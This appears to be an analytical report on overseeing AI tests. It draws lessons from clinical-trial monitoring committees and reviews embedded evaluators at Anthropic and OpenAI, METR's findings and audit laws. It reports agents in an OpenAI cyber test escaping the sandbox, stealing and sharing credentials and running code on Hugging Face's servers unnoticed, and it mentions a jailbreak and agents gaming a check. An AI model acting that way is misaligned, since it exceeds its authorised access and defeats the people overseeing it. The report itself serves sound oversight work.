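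In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the treatment. The committee can see how the groups compare, usually through a statistician who has no other role in the trial. The investigators cannot see early results because these might change whom they enrol, how they treat patients and how they judge the outcomes, as the experiments on blinded assessors suggest. The sponsor cannot see them either, because it could adjust the trial to fit them. Committees typically hold an open session, where the sponsor can report on practical matters, and a closed one for the comparative results.

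Blinding in an AI test would reverse this arrangement. In a trial, the observers have the results and the investigators do not, whereas a blinded transcript reader knows less than the design team. Both arrangements are meant to keep information from anyone who could distort the evidence by having it.

### Fixing the stopping point in advance

Early results fluctuate, so a committee that checks often enough will eventually see an impressive difference by chance. If it looks at the data five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as a result is significant at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false positive for a treatment with no effect rises from 5% to about 14%.

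Statisticians prevent this by fixing a stopping boundary before the trial begins. One widely used method, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, makes it very hard to stop early and gradually easier later on. The result at each look is a z-score, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. At look number k out of K, the trial crosses the boundary if z is at least

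C × √(K/k)

The statisticians choose C so that the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. For five looks, C is about 2.04:

| Look | Share of the data | z-score needed to stop | Corresponding p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The plan sets the boundary before anyone has seen a result, so nobody can move it to rescue a disappointing trial, the way JPMorgan moved its risk limit. Committees still use judgment in applying it. They also consider side effects, data quality and results from other trials, and they may accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

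Under the international standard for good clinical practice, which regulators revised in 2025, the committee's job is to recommend whether to continue, modify or stop a trial. The sponsor usually makes the decision. It remains responsible for the trial and may know things that the committee doesn't. In practice, the recommendation still carries weight, because a sponsor that ignored a warning about deaths would have great difficulty defending itself to regulators and ethics boards.

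### A trial that stopped early

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored in the late 1980s, is a good example because nearly everyone expected the opposite result. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors were already prescribing drugs that suppressed those heartbeats, and the trial was supposed to confirm that the drugs saved lives.

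The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was originally designed to test only for a benefit. Its monitoring committee asked for a statistical threshold for harm as well, and first looked at the results with neutral labels in place of "drug" and "placebo". In April 1989, the committee recommended stopping two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, and the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute did so. According to the investigators' first report, 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo.

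The committee's members were specialists in the same field and could easily have shared its belief that the drugs worked. The boundary for harm gave them a reason to take the unexpected result seriously, and the neutral labels made the result harder to dismiss. One trial can't show what a committee without these protections would have done, and a difference this large might have convinced anyone. But the doctors treating the patients could not have seen the difference, because each had only a few cases and didn't know who was taking the drugs.

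### A stopping rule that works in minutes

A data monitoring committee may meet only every few months. The FDA recognises in its guidance that a committee may have little chance to influence a very short trial, and even a short trial lasts far longer than a run on an AI benchmark. In July, OpenAI's agents were sharing working credentials within half an hour of first extracting secrets from Hugging Face. No committee could convene in that time, but a committee could write the stopping rule beforehand and leave an engineer or a program to apply it.

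The threshold for pausing an AI test should also be much lower than the threshold for stopping a clinical trial. Stopping a trial too soon may leave doctors without an answer about a treatment for years, and the committee needs many outcomes before it can tell harm from chance. A needless pause in an AI test wastes some computing time and delays a score. If the test is meant to have no internet access, a single successful connection to a public server is enough to justify a pause.

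The problem of repeated looks also arises when the monitor has to interpret the agent's behaviour. GPT-5.5 made about 375 model calls per ExploitGym task. If a monitor checked each call and raised a false alarm 0.1% of the time, it would interrupt about 31% of harmless tasks at least once, assuming the errors were independent. Testers should therefore set the acceptable false alarm rate for a whole task rather than for each check. They could also use two thresholds, so that a clear breach of the network limits triggers an immediate pause and a suspicious line of reasoning triggers a quick human review.

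An observer who can only make recommendations is poorly equipped for the first few minutes, because the person who receives them may be asleep or may want the run to finish. Letting the observer pause a run without approval, and having a group outside the design team decide whether it may resume, would work better. OpenAI could have asked such a group what the agents had been doing during the two days before its restart on 7 July.

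Members of medical trial committees routinely sign confidentiality agreements and see results that could move a company's share price. This is some evidence that outsiders can be trusted with secrets, although leaked details of an AI test could help someone break into a computer, which a leaked trial result could not. A specialist can serve on several committees because each meets only occasionally. Monitoring AI tests continuously takes far more people, so the few qualified outsiders would probably be more useful writing the rules and reviewing decisions to restart tests than answering alerts at night.

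Unlike patients in a trial, an AI agent might change its test results if it learns where the stopping boundary lies. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to satisfy a check they had read about online. A developer can tell an agent which targets are off limits and tell the public who may stop a run, but keep the monitor's exact triggers out of anything the agent can read.

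## Standing outside observers: evaluators stationed in AI companies and audits required by law

A clinical trial usually has its monitoring committee before the first patient enrols, whereas METR's investigators reached OpenAI after the damage was done. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have been bringing in outside evaluators on a longer-term basis, and lawmakers have written or proposed rules for outside audits. People tend to call all of this external oversight, but the phrase covers three different jobs:

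- Model testing: outsiders test what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, usually just before release.
- Procedural audit: outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety rules and whether its evidence supports its claims.
- Live observation: outsiders watch a dangerous run as it happens and can get somebody to stop it.

An audit might have prevented some of the 2026 incidents by finding an open connection or a missing stopping rule, but only live observation could have stopped an attack once it had begun.

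Companies have the most experience with external model testing, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes, but this testing can leave large gaps. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts how AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting GPT-5.5 that defeated its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testing campaigns confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Someone who knew only that AISI had tested GPT-5.5 would therefore have been more reassured than the testing justified.

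### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report on AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they used these models themselves. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR describes its own work as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks to date.

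METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge. Two months later, in July, agents in OpenAI's cyber tests ran code on Hugging Face's servers for days before anyone at OpenAI noticed. This was close to what METR had described, except that the agents had started inside an authorised test. METR had judged the danger well, but its assessment covered only February and March, and nobody from METR was watching when the incident happened.

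The pilot combined model testing with some procedural audit, and it depended on the companies' consent. METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised it on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements. An evaluator can test a model directly, but it relies on the company for much of its information about internal use and can't easily tell whether that information is complete. "Plausibly" can reasonably be read literally here, as a judgement about what agents could do.

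To assess a chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and METR writes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it tried to mark every place where such evidence informed its conclusions.

METR (2026) judged that the chapter did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. So an invited evaluator can say publicly that its host's argument is inadequate. But a weak argument embarrasses a company less than a break-in, and METR has admitted that diplomacy influenced some of its judgements about the Hugging Face case.

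METR has also placed people closer to companies' daily work. In March, it reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks examining Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October, it reported similar work at OpenAI, done with an employee of Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. They were audits of the monitoring, so the companies' own staff still had to respond to the alerts.

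### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models and promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic picks its evaluators and isn't legally required to have any.

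The company set four requirements for them. They need expertise, including an understanding of how an evaluation can go wrong. They should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Their access should extend to training and safeguards, and they should be free to publish.

Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named first, has business ties to Anthropic that are hard to reconcile with the requirement of independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two firms have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic's fees may hardly matter to a firm as large as Accenture, but it has an interest in keeping the partnership. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't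 have other significant business with the companies they assess. The non-profits that Anthropic was negotiating with would use their own money.

METR fits the requirements better. By 15 October, six of its employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

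That is a large improvement on the terms of METR's October review of the risk report, which Anthropic had the right to veto. METR also appears to have had some bargaining power. Days earlier, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

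1. The evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
2. The evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may challenge in public.
3. The evaluator has access similar to an employee's, with about the same publication rights as at the second level. METR is here.

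METR's access would suit a thorough procedural audit. METR could also use it to watch some tests as they run, but Anthropic has not described that as part of the job.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's AI newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quote OpenAI's description of what each organisation will do.

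| Assessor | What it examines | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their alignment or the controls on them | Mostly model testing |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model testing, partly from records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Procedural audit |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, including during training | Closest to live observation |

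Goodfire will monitor training runs, but mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi, who cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is probably the audit OpenAI needs most after the decisions of June and July.

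Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce staff were due to start a six-week pilot in early December, with access to a few models, their raw chains of thought, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays Transluce nothing. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

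Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from redactions, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The prototype that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was such a model, so under these terms Transluce could have studied it for six weeks without being allowed to publish the results. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would at least give the committee a source of information other than management.

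Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will struggle to tell when OpenAI has broken that promise, because almost anything about training a model can count as intellectual property. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the group's right to explain publicly how such limits affected its work.

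### Talking to staff

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else at the company contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

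On 27 June, for example, on-call staff advised that a test could continue. No agent's transcript would record why, so an evaluator would have had to learn the reasons from the people involved or their messages. Under the present terms, an engineer who doubted that advice could hardly have told Apollo in confidence, and the dismissal of three safety researchers has given employees more reason to be careful.

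OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees or ask OpenAI to confirm something they have heard informally. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm. Readers could learn something from several refusals on one subject, provided employees had been willing to talk in the first place.

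Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same complaint about the programme as a whole. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the access is deep where it matters most for assessing safety claims.

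By early December, Apollo was complaining publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that its main questions might go unanswered. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), a brief Arabic news item, adds that Apollo's head of research said the work now covered one part of one model's training. An OpenAI employee replied that this part was the complete training run of a frontier model.

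Both statements could be true. But one claim Apollo set out to assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Even complete training records can't settle that, because the model may behave differently once staff give it real work. Apollo was at least free to complain during the pilot, so readers of its reports will know about the problem.

### Nobody outside can stop a run

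Neither company has announced that an embedded evaluator may halt a test. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board committee. That process might settle a dispute over a paragraph, but it would be far too slow to stop an agent that is using stolen credentials.

METR's six-person team at Anthropic couldn't provide much live observation. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees after allowing for holidays and illness. The team could just about cover that desk, but would have no time left for interviews, analysis or writing.

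The companies could easily give evaluators a more limited power. OpenAI, for instance, could let an embedded evaluator raise an alert that falls under its 30-minute rule. The evaluator wouldn't have to watch everything, and someone other than the design team would have to explain in writing why the run should continue.

### How limited access creates false reassurance

"Access" can mean anything from a login for one afternoon to a copy of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper combines the first two to define three levels of access.

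| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the output | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

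Their main worry is false negatives, where an evaluator misses a dangerous ability. Each kind of limit can cause them.

An evaluator with poor access to a model may mistake a refusal for an inability. The safeguards on a released version can hide the underlying model's capabilities, as OpenAI's filters did in ExploitGym. Reading the chain of thought helps evaluators tell whether a model failed or held back, and access to its internal activity makes their attempts to break its safeguards more effective.

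Evaluation results are hard to interpret when details of the test are missing. A company may report that its model failed a dangerous task without saying whether it tested a specially trained version or how many attempts it allowed. If outsiders can't repeat the test on the same model, the company can also report only the runs that suit it.

Evaluators make too few attempts when they have too little time or when limits are placed on how fast they may query the model. If a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of tries, an evaluator has a 67% chance of never seeing it succeed in 20 tries, but only about a 2% chance in 200. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest evaluations in their scheme exceed 20 business days.

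These levels are useful for model testing, but live observation also requires information about the test environment. An evaluator with AL3 access could know nearly everything about a model and still miss an open internet connection in the company's test network. To find it, the evaluator would need network logs and a description of the sandbox. Deep access also doesn't imply independence. Goodfire may get the deepest view of the models among OpenAI's assessors, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

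### Secrets

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to get around them, and a leak would help attackers. Even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. People who assess several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, and supervising visitors takes staff away from other work.

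Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use. Evaluators can examine some of a model's internals through a controlled interface, without receiving a copy. Companies can give evaluators temporary accounts, restrict each account to what the task requires and log what evaluators open. Confidentiality agreements, reading rooms and background checks address much of the remaining risk, and a single contact person reduces the burden on staff. More advanced tools would let outsiders run checks on data they can't see, but these tools are still too slow and cumbersome for large models.

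Anthropic already uses some of these methods. Its embedded METR team works separately from the METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects, and those researchers can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture by default because evaluators may also work for competitors, but says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

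Much of the conflict is about publication. For its November report on how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, METR had access to internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions meant the public would have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

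Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish didn't dispute this. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The argument is serious, and it also favours the company commercially.

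A second reader with access to the unredacted report could check METR's reasoning without making it public. OpenAI's board committee will have that role for Transluce's findings, though the committee is part of the company being assessed. A government institute would be a more convincing second reader, at least where it doesn't run the same kind of test itself. The objection to publishing is weaker for reports on misconfigured sandboxes and missed alerts, since competitors gain little from knowing who ignored a warning.

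### Europe's code and its exceptions

The companies' programmes are voluntary, and this year's evaluator could be gone next year. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is somewhat firmer because, although signing is also voluntary, it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk must have qualified independent evaluators test the models, in addition to testing them themselves. The Code allows two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looked for a qualified evaluator early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

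Evaluators qualify through expertise, sound information security and a promise to protect commercial secrets. These conditions ensure competence and discretion but not financial independence, since the company appoints the evaluator and can pay it. However, a signatory may not store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and results without permission, which makes it harder for the company to learn the test and prepare its model for it.

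The Code also requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. It allows for best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which Charnock and colleagues match to their three levels of access. A company and its evaluator could therefore disagree widely about what the Code requires and both have reasonable arguments.

A signatory has to complete the full assessment before it places a model on the European market. A prototype that stays inside the company may never need an outside evaluation, so the Code is poorly suited to the tests that went wrong in 2026.

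### Illinois, California and the White House

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual procedural audits. An auditor who comes once a year can't interrupt an attack, but could ask the questions that METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI excluded, such as who approved the restart on 7 July. To be useful here, the audits have to cover tests of unreleased models, not just released products. It also matters who picks the auditor, as the Gujarat experiment suggests.

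Under the 2025 text of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would be better protected in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. The attorney general would consider an applicant's independence from the AI industry before granting a licence. But developers could choose among the licensed organisations, so a strict one might lose customers to a lenient one. The attorney general could revoke licences to discourage leniency, but a similar threat did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

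AB 1405, another California bill, would regulate the auditors. Its 2025 text would create a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by anyone on it. This could help buyers find an auditor and avoid a bad one, but the register wouldn't require any developer to commission an audit. Neither California bill would require an observer to be present during testing.

The broadest commitment in the United States, the White House accord of 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which also notes that nobody has settled who should fund these outsiders, how much they may see or whom they report to. OpenAI has presented its four agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, because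 the wording is so loose that it would probably cover most arrangements with an outsider.

According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei published a second essay around the start of December that goes further, listing five elements he thinks AI legislation needs. A law could give evaluators rights that companies have so far controlled, above all the right to return after an unfavorable report.

### One evaluator in many places

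METR has investigated OpenAI's incident, is due to report on Anthropic's and has been discussing a review of AISI's. It has six people inside Anthropic and an assignment at OpenAI. METR's *Featured Research* shows that the organization also tests new models before release, partners with AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

An organisation that sees several companies' records can notice a common cause, as someone might have done with Irregular's test network. It also learns which access it can reasonably ask for. But if METR tends to overlook a certain kind of failure, it will do so in every one of these reviews, and readers may take the reviews' agreement as confirmation.

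METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is probably shorter of people who can do the work than of money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the difficulty for evaluators in general is who pays, and that they need a viable business model. Smaller groups may well have this funding problem.

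The shortage also weakens the rules. A company that can't find a qualified evaluator may use the exception in the EU's Code, and a law that requires yearly audits may lead developers to hire consultancies that already sell them other services. Training more evaluators would take years, but network security firms could take over some of the work sooner, because checking whether a sandbox has a route to the internet requires little knowledge of language models.

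Many of the people who can do the rest have worked for both AI companies and outside evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving was at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist. People often move in the other direction too. In mid-2025, Tomek Korbak worked at AISI and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them this autumn.

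Former employees know where a company keeps its records and which answers are evasive. But they may also share the assumptions that an outsider is supposed to question. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a conflict of interest even if the evaluator's employer, such as METR or AISI, has none. Personal ties could also bias an evaluator against a company. Apollo, for example, is now assessing the company that dismissed a former Apollo researcher.

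A waiting period before evaluators may join a company they have assessed would reduce the conflict but would make a scarce job less attractive. Disclosure would be less burdensome. OpenAI already screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, but OpenAI is the company being assessed, and the public doesn't see the result. Evaluators could publish their staff's previous employers and any current talks with developers about jobs alongside each report.
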